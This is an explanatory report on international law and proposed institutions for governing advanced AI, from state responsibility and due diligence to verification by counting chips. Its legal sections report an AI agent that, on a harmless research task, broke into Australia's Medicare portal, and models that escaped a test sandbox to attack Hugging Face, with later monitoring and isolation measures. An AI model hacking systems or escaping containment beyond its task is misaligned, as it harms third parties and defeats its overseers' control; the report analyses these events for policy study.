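If an American intelligence agency had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, the intrusion would be easy to attribute to the United States, but Australia would still have to identify the rule of international law that it violated.

One rule that might apply is the obligation to respect another state's sovereignty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, takes two tests from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. A state violates another's sovereignty if it infringes that state's territorial integrity, or if it interferes with or usurps inherently governmental functions. The agent entered a government server, but it did no reported damage and did not stop Medicare from working, so Australia could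 struggle to show a violation under either test. Some governments, notably Britain's, also doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace.

The rule of *non-intervention* is better established but narrower. It forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or economic policy. An AI agent that shut down hospitals until a government changed its policy would be coercing that government, but one that stole spending figures would not.

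Van Benthem also considers a case in which a state's defensive AI attacks a foreign system without the AI's operators knowing. The Commission's articles have no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the rule in question. It is hard to coerce a government by accident, but a state might violate another's territory without meaning to.

### Due diligence

A state can also be responsible for failing to restrain a private company, even though the company is not part of the state, because the wrongful act is the government's own omission. The state's duty is *due diligence*, which means taking reasonable care to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming other states. A government that took reasonable care has not breached this duty, even if the harm occurs.

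The classic case is *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State, and Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also required the smelter to install measuring instruments and follow emission limits that varied with the season and the weather.

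*Corfu Channel* added a condition about knowledge. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. It held Albania responsible, without finding that Albania had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned ships. The Court would not infer knowledge from Albania's control of its territory alone, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a victim can rarely gather direct proof inside another country.

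The most recent authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). According to the Court, the duty to prevent significant environmental harm begins when there is a risk of it, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be. Reasonable care includes taking suitable measures, paying attention to scientific information, assessing risks, and notifying states that may be affected. States with greater capabilities must do more. A state may also be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*.

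This reasoning extends naturally to AI, with a developer's test environment in place of the smelter or the power station, but that extension is not yet settled law. The climate opinion concerns the environment, and the International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, cover only harm through "physical consequences". In 2021 the United Kingdom said there was too little state practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence specific to cyberspace. Just Security's article says only that international law "arguably" imposes such a duty for AI agents.

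### What the United States knew, and what care was due

If the duty applies, Australia would have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the risk. American officials can hardly have known about the Medicare break-in while it was happening, because OpenAI itself did not find out for 54 days. The attack on Hugging Face could not have served as a warning either, because the agent broke into the portal three weeks before OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox.

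Australia's best evidence is the order the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June, six days before the Medicare break-in. It showed that the US government knew frontier models could find and exploit software flaws, and that the government could act against a developer within days. But the order was about foreigners using a model. It does not show that officials expected an agent with a harmless research task to break into a foreign government's server on its own.

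In the Hugging Face case the danger was easier to foresee, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack with filters switched off. Any careful regulator would have asked what would happen if the models got out. Since OpenAI's disclosure in July, no government hosting a frontier developer can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents have affected dozens of third parties.

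The climate opinion suggests that due care means a government should require developers to assess the risk before a dangerous test, isolate the systems and report any escape quickly. The measures OpenAI adopted after the breach give some idea of what was feasible. According to Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии*, they include strict network isolation and an automated monitor that raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour. The model is paused if a specialist has not checked the alarm within 30 minutes. A court would be wary of hindsight, because a precaution that looks obvious after an accident may not have been standard before it. The 30-day delay in telling Australia is harder to excuse, since OpenAI already knew about the breach. OpenAI attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts.

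Australia would also have to prove significant harm, which may be its biggest difficulty. The agent saw aggregate statistics and file names, and officials had to spend time investigating, which is far less serious than ruined crops or sunken ships. Hugging Face suffered a much more serious intrusion, but it is an American company and was attacked from the United States. Unless another country can show serious harm to its own territory or people, that incident is a domestic matter and no state has a claim.

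### Who could bring a claim, and where

| Claimant | Against | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | United States | International Court of Justice | The United States must consent |
| Australia | OpenAI | Australian courts | Proving a guilty state of mind in a criminal case |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | American courts | Proving negligence or recklessness |
| A third state | United States | International Court of Justice | Consent, and proof of serious harm to that state |

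A state that wins its claim has substantial rights on paper. Under the Commission's articles, the responsible state must stop the wrongful act and may have to guarantee that it will not happen again. It must also make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving *satisfaction*, such as a formal apology. Article 39 reduces reparation if the victim's negligence contributed to the injury, so the flaw in the Medicare portal could count against Australia.

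An injured state may also take *countermeasures*, which means suspending one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, for example under a trade agreement, to induce the wrongdoer to comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. They are risky because the state taking them is itself in breach if the other state did not break the law. A small country would be cautious about using them against the United States.

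Australia got some redress without going to court. According to Kommersant, OpenAI apologised and promised technical help and money to protect critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime and whether the law is adequate. But OpenAI's promises were voluntary, and the company wants to keep doing business in Australia. It might have offered less to a country with a smaller market.

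### Where present law falls short

The defenders' case depends on courts or governments enforcing these rules, but no international court can hear a claim against a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. Australia could therefore sue the United States there only if Washington agreed to the case or had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in a relevant treaty. *Trail Smelter* could go to arbitration because Canada had agreed to it. A state that wins may also struggle to collect damages. The Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and the two countries did not settle the debt until 1992.

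National courts can deal with companies directly, but they have hardly begun to decide what care an AI developer owes. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thinks a criminal case would probably fail because the company would have to have been at least reckless. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue*, however, argues that a developer that switches off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside could be liable under the recklessness provision of the American computer-crime statute.

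A civil claim for negligence is more promising, and Calo expects it to get easier, since later defendants cannot say that nobody foresaw such an escape. Courts could develop a standard of care through such cases, but only if somebody sues. Hugging Face's head said in July that his company would not sue for now.

Compensation also works badly for very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution costing $10 billion would be worth it for the world, but the threat of a lawsuit would not give the company enough reason to take it. A state has more resources, but the same problem arises when the damage exceeds what it can pay. If the harm were human extinction or the permanent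 loss of control over AI, there would be nobody to compensate and perhaps no court to order payment.

### Can due diligence prevent harm?

Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that due diligence is itself a duty to prevent harm. According to the climate opinion, the duty applies as soon as there is a risk, and a state that waits for a disaster before regulating has already breached it.

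Under Article 14(3) of the Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. A state could therefore have a duty today to prevent a catastrophe, but nobody could hold it responsible for failing until the catastrophe happened. However, steps such as risk assessment can be separate obligations. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact. The court ruled this way even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government that let a developer run a dangerous test without a risk assessment would be in breach even if nothing went wrong.

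States could also make the duty more specific without creating a new body. They could write precise rules into national law, as Australia may do by requiring developers to report security breaches within 72 hours. Just Security's article recommends testing before and after release, systems for detecting failures, limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. If enough governments required such measures, courts could treat them as the ordinary standard of care. The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the duty covers non-physical harm.

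All this would be worth doing, and it might be enough for incidents like the Medicare break-in, which are recoverable, leave evidence, and make the next one easier to foresee. The reply is weaker for a catastrophe that gives no warning. The *Trail Smelter* limits worked because both governments had agreed to them and instruments at the smelter recorded its emissions. The Court could rule on the Costa Rican road because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction and Nicaragua could see the road. Other countries cannot see a training run inside a data centre. A government with greater capabilities is responsible for taking more care, but those capabilities also make it the only government able to judge whether a developer has taken that care.

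A state that fears harm from a neighbour also may not investigate on the neighbour's territory without permission. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had broken the law first. Australia would be in a similar position if it broke into OpenAI's servers to find out what the agent had done, so under existing law it has to ask.

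## What new institutions have been proposed, and how would they work?

Under existing law, a government worried about a data centre abroad can do little more than ask about it. Advocates of new institutions want to give it more, such as shared evidence, agreed standards, a vote on how a joint project develops its models, or inspectors with a right of entry. *International AI Institutions* counted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, which differ greatly in how much sovereignty a state would give up. Joining a panel of scientists would require giving up almost none, while joining an international monopoly would mean giving up the right to build advanced AI independently.

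### Four bodies with limited powers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that could be new or could grow out of existing organisations. Some of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models these bodies would study or regulate. The table lists them by how much they would limit state sovereignty, from least to most.

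| Body | Who would join | What it would decide | What happens to a state outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Governments, which might nominate the experts | What the evidence shows about AI's risks and benefits | It can still read the reports |
| AI Safety Project | Governments and developers worried about AI risk, then others | Which safety research to pursue | It can use published safety findings, but may get no share in other inventions |
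| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Which AI to buy or build, and who may use it | It gets no preferential access |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, possibly with companies and civil society | Safety standards, and perhaps whether members meet them | It might lose access to AI, chips or markets |

Ho and colleagues do not set voting rules for any of the institutions they propose. For the commission, they suggest borrowing a procedure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists and government representatives approve the main documents line by line. Any amendment must agree with the underlying scientific report, so governments can argue about the wording but not change the findings.

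The UN's Scientific Panel on AI already does much of what the commission would do, and it faces the shortage of research that Ho and colleagues predicted. The IPCC's assessment, by contrast, drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Critics quoted in *International AI Institutions* add that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, and that researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The lack of data is harder to fix than the lack of earlier assessments, because time alone will not make companies share their data.

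The AI Safety Project would be a large joint laboratory, like the particle-physics centre CERN. It would need access to leading models, but developers may refuse because a visiting researcher could copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. However, much of the work doesn't require a leading model's weights. Researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities by sending it requests over the internet, and those who study models' internal workings can often use an older one. A harder problem is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good.

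The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. It could also offer access as a reward to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. But a general-purpose model useful enough to attract members may also be dangerous if misused, so sharing it more widely would increase the risk that the other bodies are supposed to control.

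How much sovereignty members would give up under the Governance Organization depends on how it monitors them. In the mildest version, governments would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stronger organisation would check whether each government had adequate laws and enforced them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, works this way, and many states that are not full members follow its standards because they think it is in their interest. The strongest version would send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

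They also worry that standards will come too late, since frontier models become outdated and widely available within a year. A small group of leading states could agree faster but might struggle to persuade other countries to accept rules they didn't help write.

### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed design for such an organisation is *jurisdictional certification*, which Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023). It would work as follows:

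1. States set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for how a government should oversee civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, for example by licensing developers and making them liable for harm.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and how well its regulator enforces them. It certifies the state as a whole, and does not license companies or models.
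4. Certified states ban imports of goods from uncertified states if AI went into making them.
5. Certified states can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

A state outside this system would have no legal duties under it, but its companies would lose customers. That partly solves the main problem with consent-based institutions, which is that states usually lose nothing by staying out.

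The pressure to join grows with the number of members. Suppose a country gains $20 billion a year from having lax AI rules, and exports $100 billion of goods made with AI. If certified states buy 10% of those exports, staying out costs it up to $10 billion in lost sales, so it keeps its lax rules. If they buy 30%, staying out could cost it $30 billion, so it has good reason to join. It therefore matters who joins first. A club that included the United States, the European Union and China would put strong pressure on other countries to join, but one without them might never grow large enough for its sanctions to work. A country with a huge domestic market also has less to lose from exclusion.

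Civil aviation is the main precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets minimum safety standards and audits governments' ability to enforce them. Its Council, a group of states elected by all members, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, and a state that does not comply must notify ICAO of the difference. An AI organisation could copy this arrangement, in which states agree once on a procedure and then let a specialised body update the rules.

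States with valuable markets, rather than ICAO itself, impose the sanctions for failing to meet ICAO standards. In May 2021, the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's regulator no longer met those standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the American regulator restored Mexico's rating. A country as powerful as the United States would itself be much harder to punish for falling short.

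AI would be harder to police than aviation. An aeroplane has to land at an airport, where officials can see which country it comes from, but a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped to design it. Users can also download a model without going through customs. Airlines and governments both want to avoid crashes, whereas a government in an AI race may see its lax rules as an advantage. Certified states would also need to justify their import bans under world trade law.

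The larger limitation is that the design covers only civilian AI, so a government could be fully certified and still run a secret military project. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that tying market access to standards holds "great promise" for civilian risks but would not stop a military race. This concession is notable because Robert Trager was also the lead author of the certification proposal.

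### Joint development by bridge powers

Other proposals would have states build advanced AI together. These are harder to rank by how much sovereignty states would give up. A certified state lets outsiders judge its laws but keeps control of its own developers. In a joint project, nobody audits a member's laws, but the member relies on the project for its best AI, and its partners may make decisions about that AI against its wishes.

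*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford University institute, is aimed at "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and compute that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. It argues that unless these countries develop advanced AI together, they must choose between two kinds of vulnerability. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off, as the United States did to foreign users of Anthropic's models seven months after the paper was published. If they limit their use of foreign AI, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

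The economic argument is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, while each country's cost of using it rises with its number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading compute cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten countries could split that for about $2.1 billion each, though they would also have to pay for researchers, experiments and failed attempts. The projection assumes that past growth of 1.9 times a year will continue, so it is a rough guide at best.

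Founding members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive rights to use the resulting models. Researchers would work together at a few central facilities, and appointed managers would run the project under the members' supervision. The blueprint leaves the voting rule to the founders. A state that stayed out could join later as a research partner or continue to use American, Chinese or open models.

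It is doubtful that such a project could reach the frontier. By the blueprint's own figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each, and that clever methods can make up for some of the difference. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count includes people born in those countries who already work for American companies.

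The project would not be fully independent either. In practice its chips would have to come from American companies, so the US government could still slow it down by blocking the sales.

The joint project's members would also have to show that it was worth more than a free open model. The blueprint says in one place that open models trail closed ones by more than six months, and in another that some are only three months behind in certain capabilities. If the gap stays that small, many governments will reasonably prefer the free model. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to grow because governments will stop companies from releasing models that could help people build weapons. This is plausible, but the joint project would then also have to keep its own best models secret.

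### Intelsat and weighted votes

The bridge powers would build AI without the leading states, but Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed a design that includes the strongest one. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases the design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is close to what *advanced AI* means here.) Forethought argues that Intelsat is a useful model alongside CERN and the Manhattan Project because the main users of advanced AI will probably be companies and consumers rather than scientists or armies.

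The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964, when American satellite technology was far ahead of everyone else's. Members received votes in proportion to their investment in the system. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes. It could block any decision, but it needed at least another 12.5 percentage points from other members to pass an important one, so they had some influence from the beginning.

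A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. No member of the Board of Governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. If the board could not agree unanimously, an important decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and together they held two-thirds of the votes
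- all but three of the governors voted for it, however few votes they held.

If its funding gave the United States 40% of the votes on a board of twenty governors, it would need at least three other governors with another 26.7% between them to reach the two-thirds required to pass a proposal. The other nineteen would hold only 60%, so they could not reach two-thirds without the United States, but they could overrule it if seventeen of them agreed. The United States would therefore need three allies to block a popular measure.

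Under these rules, the United States kept a leading role and shared the costs, while its partners got a vote on a system they could not have built alone. Intelsat also limited competition by requiring members to consult the others before setting up a separate international satellite system, to consider whether the new system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Non-members were free to build their own systems, and the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

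As with the original, the main rival would probably stay out of an AI version. That was tolerable for satellites, because two telephone networks can operate side by side without endangering anyone. If China stayed out of an American-led AI project, the two could race. Voting rules are also a harder issue for AI, because a country outvoted on whether to train a dangerous model may face consequences worse than the money it would lose if outvoted on telephone prices. The founders could require larger majorities for such decisions, but that would give more members a veto.

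### A nuclear-style club

The remaining designs deal directly with military competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three main regimes that states could create: a non-proliferation club, verified limits on everyone, and an international monopoly. They also consider the possibility that one state gets so far ahead that it dominates the rest, which would require no agreement.

The non-proliferation regime, called "NPT+", is named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few leading states would keep advanced AI, agree on norms for its use, and prevent it from spreading to other states, for instance by controlling chip exports. In return, the excluded states would get access to its benefits, probably by using models that stay on the members' computers. The members would make the important decisions, and excluded states would have little say over rules that affected them greatly.

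States would therefore lose very unequal amounts of sovereignty. The leading states would give up little, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the regime the most feasible of the three. The leading states could even impose parts of it without anyone else's consent, as the United States did when it restricted exports of advanced chips. A country that cannot buy chips remains formally sovereign, but another state is limiting what it can build.

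The nuclear precedent also shows how such a regime can weaken. Firms in member countries want to sell to customers outside them, and governments overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced their strict controls on exports to communist states with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Success can also weaken a regime, because governments put less effort into preventing a catastrophe that seems remote.

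The main objection to a non-proliferation regime is that even a small club may still cause a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union had less reason to race for nuclear weapons once each could survive a first strike and retaliate, because more warheads then added little. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that advanced AI might never reach a point where further advances matter so little. Suppose each member's AI projects have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 87% with ten members and about 45% with three, which is still too high. If each member's annual risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the total for three members would be only about 6%, however long they continued. A non-proliferation regime is therefore a good solution only if AI becomes safer as it improves, or if members lose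 interest in taking risks to get ahead.

### Limits that bind the leading states too

Under *verified limits*, every member, including the leading states, would accept the same restrictions on developing AI. A typical rule would forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute. National governments could enforce it, with a third party checking compliance, or an international body could have the power to refuse permission for a large run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty of this kind. The leading states would give up much more sovereignty than in a non-proliferation club, because the limits would stop them from doing something they could otherwise do.

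To be credible, such a regime has to detect a secret project and shut it down in less time than the cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the cheater needs twelve months, inspectors take five to find the project, and governments take four to shut it down. The regime works with three months to spare. If better methods let the cheater finish in six months, the regime fails, even though the inspectors are as good as before.

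Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour simple rules, such as a ban on all training runs above a given size, over rules that distinguish good uses of compute from bad ones. They also argue that a state will be reluctant to join an agreement if its collapse would leave that state worse off than its rivals. Limits could even make a collapse more dangerous, because holding back the leader gives others time to catch up. Several states might then be close enough to a breakthrough to be tempted to cheat.

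Their strongest evidence against this regime comes from a review of arms-control treaties since 1868, in which they found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons to rely on instead. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once those defences began to look workable.

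The finding is weaker than it first appears, though, because it rests on only a handful of cases. The same list of treaties includes the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites. That agreement isn't a counterexample, because both sides had other missiles that could do the same job. So major powers have accepted intrusive checks, but only where the weapons were replaceable. Very few military technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so there is little history from which to predict what states would do about AI.

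### An international monopoly

A monopoly would go further by putting all the most advanced AI development in a single international body. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, in which an American government committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium mines. The committee saw "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection, because inspectors would have to judge whether each nation was using its nuclear plants peacefully, and every doubtful case would cause a dispute. Under international ownership, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

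An AI monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips instead of uranium. Inspectors would not need to judge the purpose of each training run, because no state would have enough chips for a large one. Monitoring would therefore be less intrusive than under verified limits, but states would lose more sovereignty overall, because they would have to rely on the international body for a technology that could affect their economies and security.

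Governments would need some assurance that the body could not turn against them. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss giving the major powers digital keys, all of which would be needed to start a training run, so each key holder would have a veto. A cruder option is to put the data centres somewhere exposed, where any major power could destroy them if it felt threatened. Neither measure gives much assurance to small countries, which would have no key and no means of destroying the data centres, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states in the Global South to be wary.

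The 1946 plan failed, and technical progress would make a monopoly on advanced AI harder to maintain. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision has halved about every six months. If that rate held for advanced AI, a model that requires 64,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years. The monopoly would then have to control far smaller collections of chips, or use its lead to defend against whatever others built with them. The researchers do not recommend one regime over the others, because they think it is too early to know how AI will develop. They recommend starting with measures that would help under any of the regimes, such as tracking advanced chips.

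### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in June 2026

Two leading developers have since asked for something close to verified limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, reported that AI was speeding up the company's own research and warned that AI might eventually design its successors without human help. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

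According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company asked for a way to make a pause possible, but did not promise to pause alone.

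A few days later, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation. It said one of the organisation's goals should be coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society can keep up. An organisation that could order a slowdown would need much more authority than one that could only recommend it, and the leading states would have to decide which they were willing to create.

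Altman's next proposal was closer to a certification club. In an op-ed described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he suggested a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". A country outside it could presumably lose access to American models. Altman also argued that no single country should dominate AI, but it is hard to see how the forum would prevent this unless other members could outvote the United States, as Intelsat's rules allowed.

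Both companies also sought national rules that month. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asked for a US federal framework and a stronger federal AI safety institution, and Anthropic (2026) wrote its own policy framework mainly for the federal government. National rules could be a first step towards an international body, because certification would require competent national regulators.

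Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before calling for a pause. A pause could protect a company that was already ahead. But Anthropic's motives are not evidence of whether a verified pause would work, and its conditions are much the same as those independent researchers had identified two years earlier.

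### One central body or many overlapping ones

Several of these institutions could exist at once, so governments also have to decide how far to combine them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international regimes, such as those for trade and the environment.

They found that a central body has more political weight than a collection of small ones. It also saves effort, which matters most to poor countries that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings. If well designed, it can also prevent *forum shopping*, in which a state takes an issue to whichever organisation is most likely to give it the answer it wants.

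On the other hand, large institutions can be slow to act and hard to reform, a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months. A central body also faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because states that dislike the rules will stay out. Forum shopping may also help a weak state that keeps losing in one organisation get a fairer hearing in another. Cihon and his colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than having many separate ones.

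In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, predict that AI will be governed by a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. AI raises scientific, commercial, military and human-rights issues, and existing organisations already deal with each. States that would never agree on military AI might still cooperate on technical standards. Another reason to expect a regime complex, according to *International AI Institutions*, is that governments have increasingly preferred to extend existing bodies and sign non-binding agreements rather than found new organisations by treaty.

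Whether one institution or several would work better depends on the task. Two scientific panels can check each other's work, and if one safety laboratory fails, another may succeed. Limits on dangerous training runs are better set by a single institution, because developers can move to wherever the limit is loosest. If one group of states caps training runs at a certain size and another allows runs ten times larger, the higher cap is the real limit worldwide. Certification falls in between, because competing American and Chinese systems could both improve safety among their members, but a state that failed one bloc's audit could trade with the other bloc instead.

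However, a single set of limits could begin with only some states. The FATF started with the G7 countries and grew to about forty members, and Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has about 190 parties, back to talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. An AI agreement could grow the same way if it began with the states that have the most compute. Without them, a treaty would not cover most frontier development, even if every other country signed it.

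## How far would inspection and enforcement reach into a state?

If the United States and China agreed to stop their largest training runs, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Most proposals for *verification*, or checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, start with compute. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model is falling, and the fewer it takes, the further inspectors would have to reach into a country.

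### Why inspectors would count chips

Compute is easier to count than the other two main inputs to AI, algorithms and data. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that people can copy, share or steal algorithms and data, whereas the supply of chips passes through several chokepoints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) identifies the companies involved. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new AI chips, although China is developing its own supply chain.

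Large collections of chips are hard to hide. One Nvidia H100, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think a site of that size is easy to find, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

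### How better algorithms multiply the sites

A training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) would take about 29,000 chips 100 days to complete. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ over the 100 days. Intelligence services could probably find that many chips.

Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first takes 29,000 chips will take about 3,200 two years later. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same capability will take about 800.

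As the computing power needed for such a run falls, the number of places where it could happen rises in proportion. The blueprint for bridge powers put American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips. Dividing that stock by the number of chips the run needs gives the maximum number of separate clusters that could each carry it out.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Power for the chips alone | Most clusters the American stock could fill |
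|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 20 MW | 37 |
| 2 times | 7,200 | 5 MW | 150 |
| 3 times | 3,200 | 2.3 MW | 340 |
| 6 times | 800 | 0.6 MW | 1,300 |
| 10 times | 290 | 0.2 MW | 3,700 |

The last column is an upper limit for the current stock of chips, because companies keep many of them in much larger clusters. But the stock is growing, and the column leaves out any chips bought over the two years. An inspectorate that would need to cover only a few dozen American sites today might have to cover hundreds, or more than a thousand, by the time its treaty took effect.

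Estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put it between two and six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) inferred a value of about 3.5 from the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute, and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but it had few data points and warns that the method is unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60. If *r* were 60, eight chips would be enough after two years, and no inspectorate could watch every set of eight chips.

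Some evidence indicates that the problem may be less severe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both helped large training runs more than small ones. If so, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growing compute budgets. A treaty that stopped budgets from growing might then also slow the fall in chip numbers. That would greatly help inspectors, but the finding relies partly on extrapolation.

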